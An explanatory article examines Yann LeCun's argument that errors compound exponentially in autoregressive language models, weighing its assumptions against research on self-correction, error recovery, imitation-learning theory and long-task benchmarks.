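# Yann LeCun's argument that errors compound in autoregressive language models

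## What did LeCun argue, and has he changed it?

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award and a former chief AI scientist at Meta. Since 2023 he has argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a flaw that training can reduce but never remove. In his view, because LLMs write one small piece of text at a time and each piece carries some risk of a mistake, the chance that a whole answer is right falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. The argument contains three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others: that the formula follows from its assumptions, that real models meet those assumptions, and that this is why models make things up.

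An LLM is an autoregressive model, which means it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each one on all the tokens before it. LeCun described this loop on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case or a wrong date in an otherwise accurate biography.

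### The formula

LeCun draws the argument as a tree in which each path is one possible text. The tree splits into thousands of branches at every step, one for each token in the vocabulary. The correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it, which also has many paths because most questions can be correctly answered in more than one way. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model can start with "Canberra" or "The capital is" and stay in the smaller tree, but it leaves when it writes "Sydney". A path that leaves can't return, because the branches of a tree don't rejoin.

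Let e be the probability that a newly produced token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. (This e is an error rate, not the mathematical constant 2.718.) The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e. If the risk at the second token is the same, and does not depend on what happened at the first, then both stay inside with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). For an answer of n tokens:

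P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

At e = 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. The half-life is the length at which the chance of a correct answer drops to one half. Solving (1 − e)^n = 1/2 gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e), which for small e is close to ln 2 / e. At e = 1% that is 69 tokens, or roughly fifty English words.

| Per-token error probability (e) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Half-life |
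|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 tokens |

Cutting e by a factor of ten allows answers about ten times as long at the same reliability. The formula rules out a model that is never wrong at any length, but it allows for one whose e is so small that errors are rare at the lengths people ask for. At one error in ten million tokens, for example, a 10,000-token answer is right 99.9% of the time. To conclude that autoregressive models are hopeless, LeCun also has to assume that training cannot push e low enough for the lengths people want.

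### From the 2023 debate to the 2025 slides

LeCun presented the argument on 24 March 2023 at an NYU debate on whether language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding. NYU's *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* lists the debate as the prelude to a two-day conference. He also set out the argument in a Twitter thread, where he described his slides as his opening position statement for the debate. A Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), preserves the wording. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require LLMs that are no longer autoregressive but keep their fluency.

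In a May 2023 talk at Northeastern University, LeCun predicted that in five years "no one in their right mind" would use autoregressive LLMs, because better architectures would have replaced them. *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern*, an attendee's notes, records the prediction. It looks poor so far. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 LeCun himself spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars invested in an industry that counts on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, an expectation he called "complete BS". The attendee at Northeastern had suggested that compounding errors could be solved by a planner on top of the model, or by a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer.

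LeCun made the argument most bluntly in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard on 28 March 2024 (LeCun 2024). On one slide he drew both trees, wrote the formula beside them without stating any assumptions there, and declared autoregressive LLMs "doomed". He wrote that they cannot be made factual or non-toxic, and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In support, he cited a 2023 paper by Dziri, Choi and colleagues. Some accounts trace the formula to his own 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", but he did not cite it on that slide. He referred to it elsewhere in the lecture, for the architecture he wants to build instead.

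LeCun was more careful in an interview with Fridman that same month. Asked why language models hallucinate, he gave the compounding argument, so in this interview he used it to explain hallucination as well as a limit on long answers. He called the independence of errors across tokens "a very strong assumption", but still drew the exponential conclusion. Errors in real output are not independent, so the caveat matters. He also said, loosely, that the probability of a nonsensical answer increases exponentially with the number of tokens. Under his formula, the probability of a correct answer falls exponentially, while the probability of an error, 1 − (1 − e)^n, rises almost linearly at first and then levels off just below one.

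Eighteen months later, LeCun added the caveat to the slide. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a seminar at NYU on 10 September, LeCun (2025) wrote "assuming independence of errors" beside the formula. He left the rest of the slide unchanged, including the conclusions "doomed" and "not fixable".

### The long tail of prompts

Fridman objected, asking whether training text that is mostly true exerts a kind of gravitational pull towards the truth, so that a model that starts to stray tends to come back.

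LeCun said no, and described a struggle against the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of possible cases explodes as dimensions are added. Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on good answers to the kinds of questions people ask. Since people ask similar things, he thought this might cover 80% of questions. The rest form a very long tail, and the prompts in any training set are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. He said the model will "spew complete nonsense" on prompts far from that set. For example, he said that a string of random characters in a prompt can throw a model into a different mode, and that a model can answer an English question well but fail when somebody replaces a few words with their equivalents in another language.

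Fridman objected that the system isn't meant for random characters, and asked what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break it. LeCun gave no figure beyond his rough 80%. He repeated that the tail of possible prompts is too long to fine-tune for, and that a model trained to cover it would end up as a giant lookup table.

The long-tail reply is a different argument from the formula, and a reader can accept either without the other. According to the formula, any answer goes wrong if it runs on long enough. The reply is about how much of the range of possible prompts the training data covers, so it applies just as well to an answer of five tokens. It also gives up the single constant e, since on LeCun's account the error rate is low near the training data and high far from it. LeCun allowed that a model copes with prompts "that are similar" to those it has seen, so the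 strength of his reply depends almost entirely on how different a prompt can be before the model fails. His examples show that odd inputs can break a model, but not how often ordinary questions do.

### The 2026 talks

LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded to build an alternative to LLMs, and his case against them has changed. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of his lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, does not contain the formula or the two trees. LeCun begins instead by asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice.

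LeCun argues that predicting the next item works well for text and other sequences of discrete symbols but fails for continuous, noisy data such as video or sensor readings. A text model can assign a probability to each entry in a finite vocabulary, but nobody has a useful way to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He also criticizes how agents built on LLMs handle planning, saying that they go straight from a situation to an action with no means of predicting what the action will do.

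LeCun had already made both points to Fridman in 2024, in the same conversation as the compounding argument. The Brown slides use them to make his case without that argument. This is a considerable change, because the formula implies that LLMs fail at text, whereas the newer case treats text as what they are good at. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that at a summit in July he said next-word prediction is tractable but pixel-level video prediction is not.

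Other talks from the year have the same starting point. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese transcript of his September keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV, opens with household robots, self-driving cars and the messiness of the physical world. When he turns to language models, he objects that producing a token is merely a reaction and involves no reasoning. On 12 November he told a workshop at the robotics conference CoRL that a machine should predict the consequences of its actions and use search to choose which action to take, according to 网易's *LeCun：AI 研究者应放弃四条技术路线，别把重点放在 LLM 上* (2026).

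There isn't enough evidence to say that LeCun has retracted the formula. His Brown slides leave it out without explaining why, and he still criticizes autoregressive prediction. In *World Models*, a June talk at ETH Zurich with the same title as the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) called autoregressive prediction a poor model of reasoning because every token gets the same fixed amount of computation. He also still makes the long-tail reply. He told the ETH audience that fine-tuning is the only way to make an LLM safe and that somebody can always find a way to break it.

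LeCun's view of chain of thought fits awkwardly with his old argument. In the ETH talk, he said that people get an LLM to reason by tricking it into generating more tokens. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble, an investor in AMI Labs, that the method is "very, very inefficient". But if every reasoning token counts as part of the answer, his formula implies that chain of thought destroys accuracy. At e = 0.1%, a 200-token answer is correct 82% of the time, and adding 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it reduces that to about 0.5%. Someone who still took the formula at face value would object to this loss of accuracy rather than to inefficiency.

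LeCun has changed at least what he says publicly about mathematics. His Harvard lecture listed "reasoning, planning, math" among things autoregressive LLMs are not good at. In 2026 he told Gamble that language models work well in coding and mathematics because reasoning in those fields is done by manipulating symbols. He said much the same in Seoul in October, though there his reason was that code and mathematics consist of predictable sequences, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). This is a large concession, because programs and proofs are often long and a single wrong symbol can ruin one, so compounding errors ought to do the most damage there.

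### The redesign he wants

The "major redesign" on the slides is a system that works out its answer before writing any of it. In LeCun's description to Fridman, an encoder first turns the prompt into an abstract representation, a set of numbers that captures what the prompt means independently of the language it is in. A predictor then proposes a representation of an answer. An energy function, which is another neural network, compares the two and outputs a single number, which is zero if the answer suits the prompt and larger the worse it fits. The system adjusts the proposed answer in small steps to lower that number, and then a decoder puts the result into words. A hard question can get more rounds of adjustment than an easy one, which an LLM's fixed computation per token does not allow.

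LeCun conceded that LLMs can imitate this by writing many candidate answers and keeping the best, but he called that "horribly inefficient" compared with refining one answer in a continuous space.

LeCun told Fridman that the decoder at the end of his design is itself autoregressive, though he thought it could be very simple. It would still produce tokens one after another, each with some chance of error, and the design relies on that chance being tiny once the content is fixed. The long tail of prompts also remains a problem, because the energy function can be trained only on a finite sample of prompts and answers. LeCun compared this function to the reward models that developers already use to tune LLMs on human judgements, except that his system would use it while answering. If a learned model gives nonsense on prompts far from its training data, a learned energy function may well rate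 nonsense answers to such prompts as good.

Errors also compound in the planning half of the design, which is built around a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. Like the answers above, these states are abstract representations, not pixels. In the Brown slides, LeCun plans several actions ahead by applying the world model "auto-regressively in representation space". Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so an error in an early state passes into all the later ones.

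LeCun's remedy is to predict less detail. He told the ETH audience that engineers who design a wing simulate the air as small cells, each with a density and a velocity, and that a simulation that tried to follow every molecule would drift from reality very quickly. He wants to apply the same idea in a hierarchy of world models, in which the lower levels predict the near future in detail and the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail.

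In the formula, training lowers e, while abstraction lowers n. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. He says getting to the airport takes up to an hour and a half. A plan for a journey of that length in muscle movements of ten milliseconds each would have 540,000 steps. Even with only one fatal error per 100,000 steps, and again assuming that errors are independent, the plan would succeed about 0.5% of the time. The plan "get to the airport, then catch a plane" has two steps, and the traveller can work out the rest on the way, replanning as conditions change. LeCun says this kind of hierarchical planning is still an open problem, and he recommended it to the ETH audience as a PhD topic because nobody has shown how to do it.

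## Does the conclusion follow from the formula?

The algebra in LeCun's formula is right, so whether his conclusion holds depends on the formula's assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error probability e is the same at every token, errors at different tokens are independent, and nothing can undo an error. Dropping the last assumption changes the result the most.

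### Constant and independent errors

Independence matters less than LeCun's own caveat suggests. Let e_t be the chance that token t is wrong, given that every token before it was right. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(all n tokens right) = (1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_n)

and this holds whether or not errors are independent. If e_t never drops below some fixed floor, the product falls at least exponentially. If e_t keeps shrinking as the text goes on, the fall can be much gentler. With a risk of 10% divided by t, for example, a text of 1,000 tokens is entirely right about 47% of the time, and a text of a million tokens still about 24% of the time.

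The independence assumption affects how to read a measured error rate. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in ten and gets 10% of the tokens wrong in its answer, but makes no errors on the other nine. The average error rate e is then 1%, so the formula predicts that 37% of 100-token answers are right. The actual figure is 90%, and it is the same for longer answers.

Dependence can also make things worse, because a model may err more often once its own errors are in its context. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with a simple recurrence in which every earlier error adds a little to the risk at the current step. The error rate at step t is then q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. If q is 0.1% and c is 1%, the rate reaches 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. The recurrence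 is only an illustration, and its parameters don't come from data. The chance of a flawless text is unchanged, since the risk stays at q until the first error, so the extra errors matter only if the model could otherwise have recovered.

### Errors that later tokens correct

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the best-known objection in a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. Gwern's evidence was chain of thought, also called "inner monologue", in which a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of being wrong rises and then falls, which could not happen if errors only accumulated.

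This is correct about final answers, but it doesn't change the chance that every token is right. In the text "The capital is Sydney. No, it's Canberra.", the reader learns the right capital, but the wrong token remains. Because later tokens can't remove an earlier error, the chance that a text has no errors can only fall as the text grows.

LeCun's tree of correct answers could contain only flawless texts, or it could contain every text that ends with the right answer. On the first reading, the text that corrects itself after saying "Sydney" left the tree at that word. On the second, it never left, and hardly any text could, since a model can nearly always add a correction before it stops. The tree then gives no risk per token, and the result depends on how often the model makes the correction. Counting only the final answer is right for reasoning that nobody reads, but most people would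 count every claim in a biography that goes straight to print.

In a small example from *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave Llama 3 the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook, but in other runs it carried on as if the false statement were true.

Miranda proposes a two-state chain as the rival to LeCun's formula. At each step the model is either on track or off track. It goes off track with probability e and gets back on with probability r, so if p_t is the chance of being on track at step t,

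p_(t+1) = (1 − e) × p_t + r × (1 − p_t)

Suppose a text that is on track has a chance e of leaving the track at each token, and a text that is off track has a chance r of returning. The chance of being on track then levels off at r/(r + e), where as many texts leave as return. With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is about 91%. If r is zero, texts never return, and the chance of still being on track after n tokens is (1 − e)^n, which is LeCun's formula. The table shows the chance of being on track when e is 1%.

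| Recovery rate (r) | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Any constant recovery rate above zero keeps the probability of being correct from falling towards zero, but the model is usually right only if that rate is well above the per-token error rate, e.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, used the same equation for models that answer a question repeatedly. They measured the two rates in one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely fitted the measured curves across eight models. They also showed that with a perfect verifier, an outside check that stops the model from changing a right answer, e is zero and accuracy approaches 100%. But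 each step in their chain is a whole answer, and the model's input includes only the most recent one. Constant rates are a safer assumption there than within one long text, where every earlier mistake remains in the input.

### How often models recover

Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, measured both rates inside written-out reasoning. They paused two small models every 256 tokens on mathematics problems, made them answer at once, and compared each answer with the one the model gave 256 tokens later. Wrong answers became right 26.6% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Right answers became wrong only 1.4% and 1.9% of the time. In the two-state chain, those rates give long-run accuracies of 95% and 91%.

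That is probably too generous. Some of the wrong answers must have come from a model that hadn't finished its working, so getting them right later was not a recovery from an error. Recoveries were also unevenly spread across the wrong answers. Chu and colleagues ran four continuations from each pause. If every wrong answer from Qwen3 had the same 26.6% chance of being corrected in each continuation, about 71% would have been corrected at least once, but only 35.7% were. The model recovers easily from some errors and rarely or never from many others, and a single value of r can't represent that difference.

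Revision can even lower accuracy. In the chain, accuracy moves towards r/(r + e) from either side, so it falls if the model starts above that level. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without any new information. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, accuracy would settle at about 87%. The model started at 89%, and one round of revision lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

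The rates e and r also depend on the setting, so values measured in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave Mistral's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems to Llama 3.2, whose accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

Agents, which act through software tools as well as writing text, recover less often. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own and had 12 models resume from just after each one. A complete recovery required undoing the error and finishing the task, and in some tests also telling the user. The best model managed this 16% of the time without help and 27% with instructions for the repair. The software offered no way to undo 15 of the errors.

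If some errors are permanent, the chance of avoiding them all falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. Suppose again that e is 1% and r is 10%, but that one error in a hundred is permanent. That chance then halves about every 7,600 tokens, compared with every 69 tokens in LeCun's formula. He is right that a constant risk of permanent error ruins any answer that is long enough, but permanent errors may be far rarer than errors overall.

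The error rate, e, may also be low enough not to matter. In a draft post, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) calls the formula "a motivation, not a theorem". He hypothesizes that the leading labs have used more data, computing power and training to reduce the error rate until the usable length, roughly 1/e tokens, exceeds what people need.

### Key tokens

Most tokens in a text are easy. After "the United States of", almost any model will write "America". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, who also cite Gwern's objection, therefore split the text into k key tokens, which carry the important decisions, and the rest:

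P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the others. If e_non is practically zero, the chance of a correct answer depends only on e_key and the number of key tokens, k. An answer with 10 key tokens and a 1% error rate on each is right about 90% of the time, however many other tokens it contains.

Longer answers usually contain more decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend substantially on distant context, and they treat these as the key tokens. If that share holds at every length and the model has a 1% chance of error at each key token, a 1,000-token answer contains 90 key tokens and is right about 40% of the time. A 10,000-token answer is right about 0.01% of the time. LeCun's formula gives the same results with an average error rate e of 0.09%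 per token.

Reliability falls more slowly than exponentially only if k grows more slowly than length. Arbuzov and colleagues consider three cases. If k grows with the logarithm of length, reliability falls as a power of length. If k grows with the square root of length, reliability falls faster than that, but still more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions, reliability levels off.

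They offer slow growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The hypothesis also conflicts with their description of the ratio k/n as "small and stable", because a stable ratio means that k grows in proportion to length. Dependence on distant context is also a doubtful test of importance. In "the capital of Australia is Canberra", the last word depends only on the few words before it, yet it determines whether the sentence is true.

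They also point to majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen. It raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points, which they consider impossible if errors compounded uniformly. But voting could help even then, because if 37% of the answers are right and the wrong ones are scattered over many different values, the right answer is still the most common.

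### Drifting away from human text

A stronger version of LeCun's argument doesn't need e to be constant. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter called Razied put it in terms of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. An LLM learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it generates, it has to continue its own text, which is slightly different. Each new token can make the text a little less like what the LLM was trained on, and the LLM makes more mistakes on unfamiliar text.

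In Razied's chess example, a model writes that the queen has been captured when it is still on the board, a mistake not found in chess books. The model then treats the statement as true, and its later moves stop making sense. A collection of such mistakes with corrections would fix this, but Razied thought it would have to be many times bigger than the internet.

Razied supported this with a calculation comparing the probability that human writers would produce a typical text by the model with the probability that they would produce a typical human text of the same length. The ratio of the first to the second shrinks like exp(−nτ), where n is the length and τ measures the mismatch per token. So if τ is above zero, long model outputs become extremely unlikely as human text.

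The post's author replied that unlikely text need not be false. Almost any two sources of text diverge in this way because long texts involve many choices. Two historians with different writing styles would each be very unlikely to write the other's book, but both books could be accurate. A correct proof of a new theorem is also unlike anything in the training data. The calculation also has a gap. Razied took τ to be positive, reasoning that a model's text is more random than human text, but a system that always picks the likeliest tokens can produce less random text. Later in the discussion, Razied was less convinced that LLMs were doomed.

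The lack of a collection of mistakes is also a smaller obstacle than it seemed, because a model can produce its own. Zhang notes that developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train the model to check and correct its answers.

Some older evidence also counts against steady drift. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested whether the language models of its time wrote worse when continuing their own text. Quality dropped somewhat, but the loss did not grow as the preceding text got longer, apparently because the models tended to recover.

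### When imitation amplifies errors

Earlier theory gave Razied's worry some support. In the standard analysis of imitation learning, the cost of small errors could grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this need not happen with the logarithmic loss, the objective that developers use to train LLMs on next-token prediction. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, with high probability,

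shortfall against the expert ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Sequence length does not appear in this formula, where n is the number of training sequences, R is the largest total reward for a sequence, |Π| is the number of candidate models, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

The proof compares whole sequences, using the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, so there is no extra penalty when the learner strays into situations of its own making. For experts who, like human writers, don't always make the same choice in the same situation, the bound shrinks more slowly as training data grows, but it still need not depend on sequence length.

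The result implies that e falls as training sequences get longer, which is compatible with LeCun's formula. An e of 0.05% over 100 tokens and an e of 0.0005% over 10,000 tokens both give a 95% chance of a flawless text.

The theorem assumes that total reward has a fixed maximum, that the model reuses the same parameters at every position (as LLMs do), and that some candidate model matches the expert exactly. It also covers only sequences as long as those in training, so it offers no guarantee when a model writes much longer texts.

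Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped the condition of an exact match. Real models probably don't meet it, because a network of limited size is unlikely to capture all human writing perfectly. They proved that next-token training can then amplify errors. In their worst cases, the best available model has an error of at most ε² over a whole sequence, but training produces one whose error is on the order of ε² times the sequence length, up to a ceiling.

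This is the closest thing to a proof of LeCun's worry, but the error grows only in proportion to length. The growth occurs in specially constructed cases, so it doesn't show how much error builds up in real LLMs. The error is also a distance from the training distribution, and unusual text can be true.

Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that the training data contains enough information to avoid the amplification, but that the known method for doing so is impractical. With any objective that adds up a loss for each token, the amplification grows in proportion to length in the worst case. For a simplified class of models, they proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do very much better.

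### Failures of generation and failures of training

LeCun's argument starts from a model that almost always predicts the next token correctly but goes wrong when it continues from its own output. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that this is a failure of generation. The model may have learned a good plan and only made a mistake while carrying it out, in which case a program that checks each step and backtracks after a mistake could correct the error. The paper also notes that a next-token predictor can in principle represent any distribution over texts, so writing one token at a time does not itself limit what a model can express.

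They were more worried about training. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, which can let it learn a shortcut instead of how to solve the task. Their example is a star-shaped graph with several paths leading out from a central node. The model gets a list of all the connections and has to write the path from the centre to a given goal.

The only hard part is choosing the first node after the centre. Once the model sees that node in the training text, it can find every later one by looking up the next connection in the list. It learns this shortcut and gets too little training signal to learn how to choose the right path. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two architectures, and both failed even on new graphs of the same kind as those in training, although the problem is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal. Training the models to predict several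 tokens at once fixed the failure in some settings.

This is a weakness of next-token training, but it differs from compounding error because the model fails at one early decision rather than through many small risks that add up over a long answer. Backtracking can't fix the failure because the model never learned the plan.

### A theorem that assumes errors are permanent

In July 2026, Majumdar published a formal version of the exponential decay in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. Majumdar measures how far a model's text is from a reference answer and counts the text as acceptable if the distance is within a tolerance. If every token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding the tolerance by itself, the probability that a text of length L is acceptable is at most exp(−εL).

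The proof depends on the assumption that adding tokens never brings two texts closer together, which Majumdar calls monotonicity. An earlier error therefore "is not undone by later tokens", as he writes. He also assumes that errors add up. His distance measure can ignore harmless differences such as paraphrases, so not every departure from the reference counts as an error. But under monotonicity, a text that exceeds the tolerance stays beyond it whatever the model writes next.

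The theorem therefore can't settle the dispute with Gwern, because it assumes the point at issue. A distance measured only on the final answer would break the assumption, since "Sydney. No, Canberra" ends up closer to the truth than it was after "Sydney". Majumdar does prove that an outside verifier slows the decay if it can replace a faulty passage with a correct one before the model continues. A model that corrects itself in its next sentence can achieve much the same for the final answer, but his assumptions exclude that case.

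## Do long outputs fail as the formula predicts?

LeCun's formula gives the chance of success at a given length. It can also be solved for the length. If p is the chance of getting a step right, so that p = 1 − e, and s is the success rate that a user needs, the number of steps the model can complete is

n = ln s / ln p

Under the formula, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. This length, the model's half-life, rises to 693 steps when per-step accuracy rises to 99.9%, so the formula sets no fixed ceiling on length. But if a user needs a 99% chance of success, the model with 99.9% accuracy can complete only 10 steps.

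In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues derive this equation from LeCun's assumptions and draw the more hopeful conclusion that small gains on short tests can look like slowing progress while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly. They then measure how far real models depart from those assumptions.

### A test of execution alone

The test supplies both the plan and the knowledge, so a model can fail only in carrying out the steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

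Sinha and colleagues ran this task on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Larger models went much longer without a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made one in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, which doesn't fit with a nearly perfect first turn. The error rate rose as the task went on.

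To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct record, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start because the context was long. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy this way. But planted errors lowered accuracy in the large models too, and more errors lowered it further. They call a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors "self-conditioning".

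Scale alone doesn't remove the effect. The paper suggests this is because larger models are better at predicting how a text will continue, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning breaks the independence assumption in the direction that makes matters worse, but only after the first error, when it makes recovery harder.

Developers train thinking models with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Unlike ordinary models, the Qwen3 thinking models kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their training rewards correct results, which may make them less likely to continue whatever is in the context. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns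 helped ordinary models too. Asking them to check their own answers or use a chain of thought did not fully solve the problem.

In a second test, the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not add more than six numbers at 80% accuracy. GPT-5, a thinking model, managed 2,176, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432 and Grok 4 with 384. Under the formula, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps implies about one fatal error per 10,000 steps. The models that wrote far more text could add far more numbers, which is the reverse of what the formula implies if reasoning tokens count as part of the answer.

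Adding numbers is a narrow task, and a model could in principle split a long sum into parts. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents on three benchmarks that are more realistic, including one that involves online shopping.

### Harder tasks and harder steps

In a 2023 paper that LeCun cites on his slides, Dziri, Choi and colleagues tested models on problems of increasing size, such as multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell towards zero on larger problems. These scores are now out of date. The researchers also proved that errors become almost certain as a problem grows, provided that a wrong intermediate result rarely leads back to a right one. They attributed the failures to the models matching patterns of calculation from their training data. This explanation is closer to LeCun's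 argument about the long tail of prompts than to his formula.

Newer models can still do worse when they write longer chains of reasoning. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for a set of facts. On its longest inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 27.5% of the time when it answered directly, 85.8% with three or four steps of reasoning, and 33.3% with eight. A constant risk of error per step can't explain the rise to 85.8%. The fall to 33.3% is weak evidence that errors compound, because a model tends to write more steps when the question is harder.

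*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring the error rate at each step of the same task. It used two puzzles and gave the models the winning strategy. Each move went to a fresh copy of the model that saw only the current position, so earlier mistakes could not influence it. The drawback is that no copy can notice an earlier mistake, so any error is permanent. This is the situation LeCun's formula describes.

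In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move in puzzles of up to 12 disks. Majority voting on each move removes most such errors. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces by slides and jumps, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The error rate was near zero on most moves, but once n reached 12 it was above 50% on a few. Voting failed on those moves regardless of the number of votes, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

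As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé had the model play eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. A bad move often leads to a contradiction soon afterwards, which gives the model a chance to revise it. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13, or 195 moves, whereas fully isolated steps failed beyond n = 11. The hard moves also differed between models, so the difficulty did not depend on the puzzle alone.

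*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, a 2026 conference paper, also found that errors in long chains of reasoning cluster at a few kinds of token. This supports the idea of key tokens more than the assumption that e is the same for every token.

### Counting

Models fail much more sharply at counting. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan gave models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, and asked how many there were. They wrote in the first version, from May 2026, that exact counting "collapses into guessing" beyond a certain length, even when the model does extra reasoning.

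Dai and Fan have since rewritten the study with more models and narrower claims. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured 205 models, and every one with a clear result lost count at some point. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Guessing explained only some of the errors. Many wrong answers were round numbers, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors, so it had kept most of the count.

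The models' accuracy fell more abruptly than the formula predicts. With a constant risk of error, the fall from 80% accuracy to 20% takes two half-lives. The models were almost perfect at first, then typically went from above 80% to below 20% within about a tenth of their limit. The long text is also in the prompt and the answer is a single number, so there are hardly any output tokens over which errors could compound. When Dai and Fan instead asked two models to copy the string, which requires a long output, both were exact for a few hundred items and then began to corrupt it.

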